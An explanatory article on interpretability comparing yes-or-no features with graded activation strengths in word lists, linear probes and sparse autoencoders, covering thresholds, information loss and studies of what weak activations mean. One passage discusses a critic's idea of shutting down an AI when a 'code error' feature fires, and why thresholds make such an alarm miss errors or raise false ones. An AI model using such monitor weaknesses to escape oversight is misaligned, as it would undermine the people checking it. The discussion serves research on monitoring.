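# Yes-or-no features and real-valued activations in interpretability

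## What is a dictionary-like feature, and what is a continuous activation?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model in terms people can follow. These explanations are usually built from features. A feature is a measurable property of an input, or of the model's internal state as it processes that input, and it should correspond to something people can name. For example, "contains the name of a month" and "sounds angry" are both features of a sentence, although readers will disagree more often about which sentences sound angry.

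A feature can work like a dictionary entry and pick out a set of items. It can also give each item a real number, called the activation strength, that measures how strongly the item matches. A set is easier to read and check. The numbers hold more detail, but that detail is only useful if the difference between, say, 1.1 and 3.2 is meaningful.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, typically several thousand numbers long (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*). These vectors make up the model's internal state, and researchers call them its activations. The activation strength of a feature, by contrast, is a single number. Much of the field works from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space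 of activations, so researchers can measure the concept by how far a vector points in that direction.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function from a subset of the possible inputs to one or more real numbers. The feature is active on that subset. The paper's example maps each integer token to the integer's value. The definition includes both forms, since whether an input belongs to the subset is the yes-or-no part of the feature and the function's value is the graded part.

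### Two things called a dictionary

In text analysis, a dictionary is a set of words or short phrases that all count as matches for one concept (Jandot, Simard and colleagues, 2016, *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification*). People usually write these lists by hand. LIWC, a program that psychologists use to analyse texts, has more than 100 of them, including one for "cognitive processes" with over 1,000 entries (LIWC, *How It Works*).

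In neural network research, "dictionary" means a set of directions found by training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) train a small network on the activations of a language model and call its weight matrix a "feature dictionary". Each row is a vector, and a weighted sum of a few rows approximates each activation. The rows have no names, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts on which a row fires and propose one.

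Both papers use the phrase "dictionary feature", but in the older paper it refers to a count of matching words, and in the newer one to a direction in activation space. The terms "word list" and "learned dictionary" distinguish the two meanings.

### A month detector

This example compares two month-name detectors on five short sentences. The first is a word list that matches the twelve English month names, regardless of capitalization. The second is a trained detector that takes a language model's activations as input, and its scores here are invented for illustration. The third of the five sentences comes from Jandot and colleagues, who use it to show how a list of months goes wrong.

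| Sentence | Word-list matches | Highest activation strength | Above a threshold of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The lease ends in March. | 1 | 4.1 | yes |
| 2. We met in June and again in July. | 2 | 4.6 | yes |
| 3. May I help you? | 1 | 0.7 | no |
| 4. Rent is due in Sept. | 0 | 3.2 | yes |
| 5. Snow fell all winter. | 0 | 1.1 | no |

The word list's output can be read as a set, sentences 1, 2 and 3, or as a count for each sentence, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0. The trained detector gives each sentence a graded score. A threshold, a cut-off above which the feature counts as present, turns these scores into the set of sentences 1, 2 and 4. Binarising the scores means writing 1 for each sentence that passes the threshold and 0 for the others.

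The trained detector handles "May I help you?" correctly because its score depends on the neighbouring words, not because the score is graded. It still gives the correct answer after a threshold reduces its output to yes or no. The columns differ in both the form of the output and the information used to produce it, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of form alone. Most published comparisons have the same problem.

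### How the three common detectors compute their output

A word list needs only counting. If N is the number of places where a text contains a term from the list, Jandot and colleagues use

F = log(1 + N)

as the value of the feature, which comes to 0.69 for one match and 1.10 for two. LIWC divides by the length of the text instead, so that 50 matches in a speech of 1,000 words become 5.0%. Both results are graded numbers, but they grade how many matches there are. Neither grades how good a match is, since every term on the list counts the same. In the month example the percentages are 20 for the first sentence and 25 for the second, and "May I help you?" also gets 25, because one of its four words matches. (The LIWC guide itself advises scepticism about any text shorter than 25 to 50 words.)

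Lists also tend to miss a great deal. Hazenoot and colleagues tested lists of 16 terms on sentences from company reports and news articles, 2,000 for each of three topics, using a simple classifier based on the share of matching words. For environmental topics, 96% of the flagged sentences were about the environment, but the method found only 32% of the sentences that were. For corporate governance, it found 7% of the relevant sentences. A longer list would presumably find more, but it would also produce more accidental matches. For example, the researchers note that a sentence containing "green" may be about a traffic light.

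A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal representations, in the account that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives of the method. The usual kind is linear:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. With x = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. To find w and b, people first label examples as positive or negative, and training then adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two groups. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a common variant, which passes the score through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) to obtain a probability. A score of 1.5 becomes 0.82, and a score of 0 becomes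 0.5, which is a natural threshold. The output is a real number even though the labels are yes-or-no, and the labels don't record whether one positive example is a stronger case than another.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the standard way to obtain a learned dictionary, and it needs no labels. It answers a difficulty with the individual neurons of a network, which are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Knowing that such a neuron is active says little about the input. An SAE therefore looks for a different and usually much larger set of units. Its encoder computes a strength for every feature,

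f = ReLU(Ex + c)

where E is a matrix of learned weights, c is a vector of constants, and ReLU is the activation function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as a weighted sum of directions,

x̂ = a + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

in which d₁ to dₘ are the entries of the learned dictionary and a is another constant vector. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to exactly zero. When Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, their dictionaries had between about one million and 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them were active on a token.

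For a single feature, the encoder is in effect a linear probe whose score stops at zero, so an SAE already contains a threshold. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) makes this threshold explicit by rewriting the ReLU. Let p be how far the activation points along the feature's direction. The feature's strength is 0 when p is below some threshold t, and a multiple of p − t when p is above it. For example, if t is 1, the multiple is 1, and p is 5.1 on "March", 1.7 on "May" and 0.8 on "lease", the strengths are 4.1, 0.7 and 0. Because t determines both whether the feature fires and the point from which its strength is measured, raising t also shrinks every strength that stays above zero. A variant called JumpReLU keeps the threshold but measures strength from zero, so in this example it returns 5.1, 1.7 and 0.

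The single month feature is a simplification. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) selected 77 features that respond to month names from one SAE trained on the language model Mistral-7B. The twelve that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the group's total activation. This is probably because of how the model arranges the months. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral-7B and the older model GPT-2 arrange them in a circle, in calendar order, and a position on a circle takes two numbers to describe. A single activation strength can measure how month-like a token is, but it cannot also give the token's place in the year without putting December and January at opposite ends of a line.

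### From a score to a use

Each of these detectors is a function that takes an item and returns a score. In practice, researchers usually apply a threshold to the score, then pool the results, and then use them for some task. Pooling combines the values on single tokens into one value for a whole text. Suppose that the trained month detector gives 4.6 for "June", 4.4 for "July", 4.1 for "March", and zero for the other words in the first two sentences. The sum is 9.0 for the second sentence and 4.1 for the first, while the maximums are nearly equal, at 4.6 and 4.1. The means are only 1.1 and 0.8. Both sentences pass a threshold of 2 under the sum or the maximum, but neither passes under the mean, so the threshold has to suit the pooling rule.

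The steps do not always come in that order. *ActivationReasoning* (2025) describes a system that scores every token, takes the mean over the text by default, and only then applies a threshold for each concept. The results are statements that are either true or false, which the system can feed into logical rules. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, apply the threshold to single tokens, and they have a reason for it. In a passage that annotators had labelled as joyful, many tokens scored no higher on "joy" than tokens elsewhere, and no single threshold could separate the two groups. Only the very highest scores were reliable. On a collection of texts labelled for emotion, a detector that relied on those alone reached an F1 of 0.45, where averaging over all tokens reached 0.28. (F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the flagged items are correct,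 and how many of the correct items the detector flags.)

Hazenoot and colleagues pool earlier still, combining the activation vectors before they compute any score. For a plain linear probe, the score of the average vector equals the average of the scores, so the order only matters when they pool with the maximum. They take the largest value of each vector entry separately, which can produce a vector that no token had. A third option uses only the last token, because the model has processed the whole text by then. The last token worked best for environmental topics, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics.

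A yes-or-no cutoff can come at any step in this chain. A word list applies it at the start, when a word either is or is not on the list. In a smoothed word list, a trained model scores each context, and scores above a threshold count as matches. An SAE applies the cutoff inside its activation function but still outputs real numbers above it, unless its designers force the features to be binary. Pooling can turn yes-or-no matches back into a graded quantity, such as a count or a percentage. A system may also keep real numbers until the end, when someone has to decide whether to delete a message or let it through. "Discrete" therefore describes an output at some step, not whether a person wrote the detector or a training run produced it.

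The threshold also determines the firing rate, which is the share of tokens or texts on which a feature is active. The five sentences contain 26 words. If the trained detector gives a positive score to the five month words and to "winter", its firing rate is 23% of words and 100% of sentences. With a threshold of 2, these rates drop to 15% and 60%. Features in large learned dictionaries fire far less often. When fewer than 300 of a million features are active per token, the average firing rate is below 0.03% of tokens. Templeton and colleagues found that roughly 65% of the features in their largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

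### What counts as interpretable, and for what purpose

For comparing the two forms, a feature is interpretable if a person can predict when it fires and what changing it does. Bricken and colleagues include both in their test for a useful learned dictionary, and add that the two predictions should agree. One feature that Cunningham and colleagues examined does well on this test. It fires mostly on apostrophes, and removing it from the model's activations mainly lowers the chance that the model continues with "s", as in "let's".

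Predicting a feature's activation can mean predicting whether it fires or how strongly. Cunningham and colleagues tested the second, which is harder. They had a language model describe a feature and then use the description to predict how strongly it would fire on new texts. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. For the first five features in one of their dictionaries, the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The highest-scoring feature was described as firing on the number 5 and, more weakly, on personal names and some nouns. The label "the number 5" alone would account for the strong activations but not the weaker ones.

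How much that matters depends on what the feature is for. People may want to correct it repeatedly. For example, someone who notices the "May I help you?" error must choose between removing "May" from the list and raising a threshold. People may also want to pass the feature's output to another model, such as one that finds appointments in e-mails, or use it as the starting point for training that model. Or they may want to use the feature in another language. The English word list matches nothing in a French sentence about a lease that ends in "mars", while a feature based on a multilingual model's activations might still fire, possibly at a different strength.

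## How much information does a threshold throw away?

A threshold of 2 gives scores of 1.9 and 2.1 different labels, but gives 2.1 and 6 the same one. How much information is lost depends on the concept. Anger comes in degrees, so a higher score on an anger detector may mean an angrier message. A sentence either contains the name of a month or it doesn't, so a higher score on a month detector can only mean stronger evidence that it does. A simple model of each case shows how the loss varies with the threshold's position and the concept's frequency.

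### When the concept is a matter of degree

Suppose readers rate how angry each message in a large set sounds, and a detector scores the same messages. Let X be the score and Y the rating, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation. Assume X and Y are jointly normal, so each follows a bell curve and the average rating at a score of x is rx. Now binarise X at a threshold t to get B, and let p be the share of messages above the threshold.

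The correlation between B and Y is their covariance divided by their two standard deviations. Because Y has mean 0, the covariance is the average of B·Y, and because the average rating at x is rx, this equals r times the average of B·X. That average is the integral of xφ(x) from t upwards, where φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve. The derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x), so the integral is simply φ(t). The standard deviation of B is √(p(1 − p)), and that of Y is 1. Hence

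corr(B, Y) = r · φ(t)/√(p(1 − p))

The score accounts for a share r² of the variation in the ratings, and thresholding the score multiplies that share by the square of the factor after r. The table gives some values. Its last column assumes that X follows an exponential distribution instead of a bell curve, so low scores are common and the frequency of high scores falls off slowly.

| Share above the threshold | Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean (normal) | Factor on the correlation (normal) | Share of r² kept (normal) | Share of r² kept (exponential) |
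|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16% | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 0.03% | 3.43 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

Statisticians have warned about this loss for decades, mostly in psychology and medicine. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, expresses it in sample sizes. With a correlation of 0.3 and 80 cases, a standard significance test detects the relation 78% of the time. Splitting at the mean lowers that to 57%, the same rate as 50 cases without the split. Researchers in those fields often split near the middle, where the loss is smallest. But features in interpretability tend to fire rarely. If only 1% of values fall above the threshold, detecting a weak correlation would take about fourteen times as many examples as it would without the threshold.

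A cut adds its own error to any measurement error the score already has, so Cohen calls it a misconception to defend cutting on the grounds that a crude score's finer gradations don't matter. Noise lowers r, and the cut then multiplies the lowered r by the same factor as before.

*The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) gives an example of the loss in real medical data. It describes a model that predicts how patients with a liver disease will fare, partly from their bilirubin level. Keeping bilirubin as a number explained 31% more of the variability than splitting it at the median. The split was probably not the only difference between the two versions, though. The fuller account, *Dichotomizing Continuous Predictors in Multiple Regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006), uses the logarithm of bilirubin in the continuous model because a straight line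 fitted badly.

The derivation does not require X to be normally distributed. As long as the average rating rises linearly with the score, the factor is the correlation between the score and its binarised version. For an exponential distribution, the square of this correlation is p(ln p)²/(1 − p). Royston and colleagues cite its value at the median, 48%, as a sign that skew makes dichotomising worse. This holds for a median split, but the table shows the reverse for rare features. With 1% of scores above the threshold, the exponential score keeps three times as much as the normal one, because more of its variation lies in the distance between the few high scores and the rest.

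SAE features are more skewed still, because their strength is exactly zero on most tokens. Suppose that a feature fires rarely and that, when it does, its strength has mean m and standard deviation s. If the outcome rises in a straight line with strength, starting from zero, then recording only whether the feature fired keeps a share of about

1/(1 + (s/m)²)

of r². The firing rate drops out. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the yes-or-no version keeps 80%. It keeps 50% if the two are equal, and 20% if the standard deviation is twice the mean. So the 0.4% in the table's normal column is far too pessimistic for a feature that fires on 0.03% of tokens. It applies to a detector's full score, whereas an SAE has already discarded all variation below its own threshold.

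A single curve also doesn't describe the strengths of real features well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) informally notes that they often have several peaks, especially in a model's early layers. A threshold that falls between two peaks may lose little information. All of these figures also assume that a feature's strength tracks the degree to which the feature is present, which only experiments can settle.

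### When the concept is present or absent

Now suppose that 1% of texts contain the name of a month, so out of 10,000 texts, 100 have one and 9,900 don't. A detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with mean 0 for texts without a month and mean 4 for texts with one. A threshold of 2, halfway between the means, looks like the natural choice.

| Threshold | Months found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
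|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 225 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| 3.15 | 80 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that contain a month, and recall is the share of texts with a month that the detector flags. At the halfway threshold, the detector flags only 2.3% of the texts without a month, but those texts are so common that the false positives outnumber the correctly flagged texts by more than two to one. Testing the detector on equal numbers of texts with and without a month would have given a precision of 0.98 and hidden this problem.

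The AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is 0.998 here at every threshold and base rate.

The value 3.15 comes from the odds that a text with a given score contains a month. At a score of x, the curve for texts with a month is e^(4x − 8) times as high as the curve for texts without one. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds are 1 to 99. After a score of x they are therefore

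e^(4x − 8)/99

which equals 1 at about x = 3.15. At a score of 2.1, the probability of a month is only 1.5%, and at a score of 5 it is 99.9%. Both texts pass a threshold of 2, so someone who has kept only the bit must give each of them the same probability, 30%. The score is useful here even though there are no degrees of containing a month.

Binarising can still improve a simple analysis. The squared correlation between the score and the presence of a month is 0.14, because nearly all of the score's variation is noise among the 9,900 texts without a month. Binarising the score at a threshold of 2 raises this to 0.29, and a threshold of 3.15 raises it to 0.73. Cohen accepts that the true relation can resemble a step, as it does here, but argues that a curve fitted to the full score does better than a cut. In this example, the formula for the odds gives that curve. A linear model could not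 fit that curve to the raw score, and might well do better with the binarised score.

Storing the score lets people change the threshold later. They may learn that the concept is rarer than they thought, or that false alarms do more harm than misses. If the base rate falls to 0.1%, the precision at a threshold of 3.15 drops to about 0.50, and the point of even odds rises to 3.73. With stored scores, finding the texts above the new threshold takes one comparison per text. If only the bits for a threshold of 2 were stored, someone has to run the detector again.

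Features in large learned dictionaries differ greatly in how often they fire, so one threshold for all of them would be too strict for some and too lax for others. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, firing rates are roughly log-normal and span several orders of magnitude. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data, by default makes the firing rate fall as a power of the feature's rank, in line with the frequencies of concepts in natural data. A change of language can also shift the scores, so that a threshold set on English text no longer fits.

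Researchers who can move a threshold may pick the value that gives the most impressive result. Royston and colleagues report that trying many cuts and keeping the one with the smallest p-value raises the false positive rate from the nominal 5% to between 25% and 50%. In their data on liver patients, the best-looking cut on age suggested that older patients had 4.2 times younger patients' risk of death. When they chose the cut on a random half of the data and applied it to the other half, the median estimate over 50 such splits was 1.8. Researchers can take the same precaution with features by setting the threshold on one sample of texts and measuring precision on another.

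The example also depends heavily on the bell curve's thin tail. At a threshold of 3.15, only 0.08% of the texts without a month pass. If the scores had a longer tail and 1% of these texts passed, there would be 99 false alarms instead of 8, and precision would fall from 0.91 to 0.45. The problem is worse for a polysemantic feature, because its unrelated triggers may score as high as the real cases, and then no threshold separates them.

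### Counting bits in a sparse autoencoder

For each token, an SAE's output consists of which features fired and how strongly, and both can be measured in bits. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 features and exactly 32 fire on each token. There are C(32768, 32) possible sets of active features, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 362, so identifying the set takes about 362 bits, or 11.3 per active feature. If each strength is one of 256 levels, recording it takes at most 8 bits, or 256 bits for all 32. Binarising discards only the strengths, so it removes at most 256 of 618 bits, or 41%.

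Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, build a theory of SAEs on this kind of count. They imagine a sender who transmits the active features and their strengths to a receiver, who uses the decoder to rebuild the activations. The description length is the number of bits in the message. Among SAEs that rebuild the activations equally well, they prefer the one with the shortest description. As a simple upper bound they use

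L₀(B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active features, B the number of bits per strength and D the size of the dictionary. For a published SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 raw numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, although the SAE's version is not exact and captures only 93% of the variance.

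The strengths make up 455 of the 1,405 bits, or 32%. This share is a little too low, because the bound also counts the bits used to encode the order in which the sender lists the features, which the receiver doesn't need. Without those bits, the features take about 647 bits and the strengths' share rises to 41%, the same as in the example with 32,768 features.

Both counts apply when all sets of features are equally likely, but real firing rates are far from equal. A good code gives common features short names, as Morse code does with common letters. If a tenth of the 32,768 features produce 90% of the firings and features fire independently, the names take about 285 bits per token on average instead of roughly 362. The average would be lower still if some features tended to fire together.

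The number of active features may also vary between tokens. For one SAE design, *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds two peaks in the number of features per token. The lower peak comes from the marker that opens each text, which uses only 10 features. Recording a feature's strength as one of 256 levels also takes fewer than 8 bits on average when some levels are much more common than others.

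The 7 bits for GPT-2 are an assumption about storage, not a measurement of how many levels a strength needs. Ayonrinde and colleagues measure this by fixing a tolerance for the error, training a set of SAEs that stay within it, and then rounding the strengths more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the tolerance. On images of handwritten digits, about 5 bits per strength, or 32 levels, were enough. Rounding to that precision changed the mean squared error by around 0.0001, against a tolerance of 0.0150. Digits are much simpler than the activations of a language model, so the figure may not hold for them.

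Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace the rounding procedure with a formula. They count the active set exactly, with the binomial coefficient, and charge each active strength

½ log₂(v/δ)

bits, where v is the variance of the strength when the feature is active and δ is the error that the user tolerates. If v is 16 times δ, the strength needs 2 bits. If v is no larger than δ, it needs none, and then knowing that the feature fired is enough. The formula is exact for normally distributed strengths. Skewed strengths with the same variance need at most as many bits, so here the assumption of normality errs on the safe side.

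How much information can be lost depends on the task. When Fel and colleagues degraded the activations of DINOv3, an image model, image classification still worked with 20% of the variance missing, but depth estimation needed an error of no more than about 10%. A yes-or-no feature may therefore be enough for one use of a model's activations but not for another.

Using a few groups instead of two recovers most of the information that a single threshold loses. Altman and Royston write that with four or five groups the loss "can be quite small". For a normally distributed score, four equal-sized groups keep 86% of r², compared with 64% for two.

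Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, find a similar pattern in a network trained to produce bits, which are then combined into numbers. On one layer of the language model Llama 3.2-1B, the reconstruction loss was 0.0110 with 1 bit per feature, 0.0077 with 2 bits, 0.0070 with 3 and 0.0066 with 4. The second bit brought three quarters of the total improvement. However, precision was not the only difference, since the number of features in regular use also fell from 5,464 to 2,841. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, also report a higher reconstruction error for strictly binary features.

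Some work that applies information theory to SAEs uses measures other than bits. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) measure the size of a description by its number of active features, so specifying a feature's strength adds nothing to the size, however precise the strength is. Their model of the data also treats each concept as either present or absent. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) instead measures a feature's contribution by its average strength, so doubling every strength would double the total without adding any information. Neither measure can show how much information binarising loses, because neither depends on how many levels of strength a user can tell apart.

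The share of the information that lies in the strengths also depends on what counts as one feature. Fel and colleagues group directions that fire together into blocks, so one block can hold a concept with several dimensions, such as the months arranged in a circle. In their tests, blocks of two to four directions generally gave shorter descriptions than single directions, mostly because identifying the active features took fewer bits. If the 32 active features always came in fixed groups of four, the sender would need to name only 8 of 8,192 blocks, which takes about 89 bits instead of 362. The 32 strengths would still take up to 256 bits, so binarising them would remove as much as 74% of the message.

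## Does the strength of an activation mean anything?

Using a threshold to turn activations into yes or no loses little if differences in strength above the threshold mean nothing. Whether they mean something depends on why a feature fires strongly on one text and weakly on another. The table lists four possible explanations and illustrates them with invented texts for a feature labelled "anger".

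| What strength measures | A text with a weak activation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of the property | "I'm slightly annoyed about the delay." | Among clearly angry texts, strength rises with the intensity that readers perceive. |
| The model's confidence | "Fantastic. Another delay." | The share of texts that are really angry rises with strength, but a mild and unmistakable complaint still scores high. |
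| Closeness to a typical case | "She slammed the door and cried." | Weak activations fall on related things, such as grief or loud noises. |
| Nothing consistent at low strength | "Preheat the oven to 200 degrees." | Texts with weak activations have little in common with the label or with each other. |

If the feature is instead strictly yes-or-no, any variation in activation strength is noise, and texts that activate it weakly should look like texts that activate it strongly. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper cited here as *Position* (2025), comes close to this view by defining an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

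The idea that strength measures degree has a theory behind it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposes that a model's representation is linear if features combine by adding their vectors and scaling a feature's vector changes the feature's intensity. A vector then represents both what the feature is about, through its direction, and how much of it there is, through its length. Olah is not confident that his definitions will last. They also describe how a model might store intensity, and don't establish whether a given SAE feature measures it.

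The explanations are hard to tell apart because a furious message is usually also a clear and typical example of anger. A good test needs cases where the explanations make different predictions, such as the mild but unmistakable complaint in the table.

### Grading examples by strength

Templeton and colleagues tested whether a feature's label still fits when the feature fires weakly. They took four features from their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, drew about 1,000 activations of each, and had Claude 3 Opus grade from 0 to 3 how well the label fit each text. A 3 meant the label cleanly identified the highlighted text, and a 0 meant the label was irrelevant to the whole passage. They plotted how often each grade occurred at each level of activation strength.

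The strongest activations all fitted the label well, and the fit got worse as the strength fell. The strongest activations of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature were nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Strength here seems to reflect how typical an example is. A transit infrastructure feature is harder to explain this way, because it fired strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels, but some of its weak activations were on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for a part.

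Templeton and colleagues also consider that weak activations might reflect low confidence, a flaw in the SAE, interference from other features, or a slightly wrong label. The grades don't distinguish between these explanations, since all of them predict that the label will fit worse when the activation is weak. The grades also can't show whether strength measures degree, because Claude graded relevance rather than amount, and a text can't refer to the Golden Gate Bridge mildly or intensely. The researchers chose the four features for their simple interpretations, so they are not a random sample.

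*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique by a researcher whose own team had trained SAEs, points out that the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature got a grade of 0. The critic compares the feature's label to calling water "the drowning liquid", because the label fits only at very high strengths, which the critic estimates from the plot make up less than 10% of the feature's activations.

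The critique also objects that Anthropic took the examples it displayed from evenly spaced intervals of strength instead of deciles. Deciles split the activations into ten groups of equal size, so they show what a typical activation looks like. If strengths follow an exponential distribution and the largest is ten times the mean, the lowest of ten equally wide intervals holds 63% of the activations and the top five together hold 0.7%. Showing the same number of examples from each interval would mean taking half of them from that 0.7%.

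This matters most if people use the feature as an alarm. The critic imagines shutting down an AI whenever its "code error" feature fires too much, and expects either too many false alarms or missed errors, depending on the threshold.

One commenter replied that removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones, and suggested weighting each activation by its strength. Weighting makes the label fit better, but perhaps not well enough. In the exponential example, the strongest tenth of activations accounts for 33% of the total strength, so two thirds of the weight would still come from activations outside the range where the label fits.

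Templeton and colleagues don't expect very weak activations to mean much. They found that setting them to zero can make features more specific without greatly increasing the reconstruction error. They also showed that features affect the model's behaviour in ways that match the features' labels, but they did this by setting activations far above their normal range. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, for instance, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. That result doesn't show what the feature does at a tenth of its maximum.

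The problem may also be less serious for other features. In a later check on the brain-science feature, Anthropic had several versions of Claude rate the concept's relevance from 0 to 10 on texts where the feature fired. Most of the texts contained the concept, although its relevance varied.

### Finding the odd text out

People usually choose a feature's label by looking at the examples that activate it most strongly, so the label can fail on weak activations even if those follow a pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by not using labels. They show a judge five short texts. Four activate the same feature, and the judge has to find the one that doesn't. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

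They trained four SAEs on different layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, allowing 32 active features per token. Each text was 32 tokens long. They highlighted the activating tokens in the matching texts and random tokens in the odd one. The four matching texts always came from the same decile of the feature's activation strengths, so they could measure accuracy separately for weak and strong activations.

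The human judges were the researchers, who typically saw 10 to 20 sets of texts for each of 56 features. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% in the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same test, and its per-feature scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The human scores were mostly higher, so the model was not finding patterns that people couldn't see.

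Accuracy was lower for weak activations but stayed well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it was above 75% even in the lowest deciles, so weak activations carry some information, at least for those features.

This is compatible with the Golden Gate Bridge result. If all of a feature's weak activations were on texts about other landmarks, a judge could easily pick out a recipe placed among them, but a grader who had only the label "Golden Gate Bridge" would give those texts low scores. The two studies also used very different models.

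Paulo and Belrose then changed the test so that all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different decile. If a feature is binary and has a single meaning, its deciles should look alike and accuracy should be close to 20%. If strength measures degree, neighbouring deciles should be hard to tell apart and distant ones should be easier. The test should also be symmetric, so that one mildly angry text among four furious ones is about as easy to find as one furious text among four mildly angry ones.

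The judge this time was a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. When it had to find one text from the lowest decile among four from the highest, it was right 51% of the time. When it had to find a strong activation among weak ones, it was right only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It almost never beat chance when the four matching texts came from a low decile.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features cannot be both binary and monosemantic, since accuracy was far above chance for many pairs of deciles. This seems right, but a large minority of features could still be binary, because the 51% is an average and some features could have been at chance while others did much better. For half of the features to be at chance, though, Llama would have needed to be right 82% of the time on the rest. That is more than the 78% that people achieved in the top deciles, where the odd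 text didn't activate the feature at all and should have been easier to find.

The asymmetry also means the test gives no clear evidence of clean scalar features, although Paulo and Belrose think a few probably exist. Closeness to a typical case might explain the asymmetry better. Strong activations might fall on nearly identical texts, and weak ones on texts that differ from the typical case in unrelated ways. We can picture each text as a point, with the typical case at the centre and the weakly activating texts at a distance of 1 from it, in directions at right angles to each other.

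- If four texts are at the centre and one is at distance 1, the weak text is clearly the odd one out.
- If four texts are at distance 1 and one is at the centre, the weak texts are √2 ≈ 1.41 from each other but only 1 from the strong text. The average distance to the other four texts is 1.31 for a weak text and 1 for the strong one.

In the second case, a judge who picks the text furthest from the others will never pick the right one. This would push accuracy below chance, as happened with Llama. Weak activations with no shared meaning would have the same effect.

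Differences between deciles might also come from single words. A month feature could always activate at 4 on "March" and at 3 on "Sept.", and a judge could separate the two groups by the word alone, without judging degree. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the activating token carries much of the information about the decile. When they replaced Llama with a small model that compares whole texts, most pairs of deciles were nearly indistinguishable, except for the highest decile, which had an AUC between 0.64 and 0.70.

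### When several features share one quantity

Strength can also measure how close an input is to a particular value of a quantity. This can happen when a model represents a concept as a feature manifold, a curve or surface in activation space on which nearby points have similar meanings. The circle of months from earlier is an example.

An SAE can cover such a circle with many features that each fire on one stretch of it, like overlapping tiles. Suppose there are twelve features, one pointing at each month, and that their strength is

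f = max(0, 2(r cos φ − 0.5))

where φ is the angle between the input and the feature's direction, and r is the input's distance from the centre. Neighbouring months are 30° apart. If r is 1, the March feature has a strength of 1 on March, 0.73 on February and April, and 0 on every other month. The 0.73 for April doesn't mean that April is mildly March, or that the model is unsure which month it is.

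Binarising these features loses no information if the inputs are always whole months, because each month activates three neighbouring features and the middle one identifies it. If the model represents dates at any point on the circle, the set of active features narrows the date down to about a month, and finding the day requires the activation strengths. More and narrower tiles would make the yes-or-no pattern more precise.

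If r can vary too, a single strength is ambiguous. The March feature has a strength of 0.73 both for March at r = 0.87 and for April at r = 1. Under Olah's proposal, r would be the intensity and the angle would be the meaning, so the strength of one feature mixes the two. Separating them would require looking at several features together.

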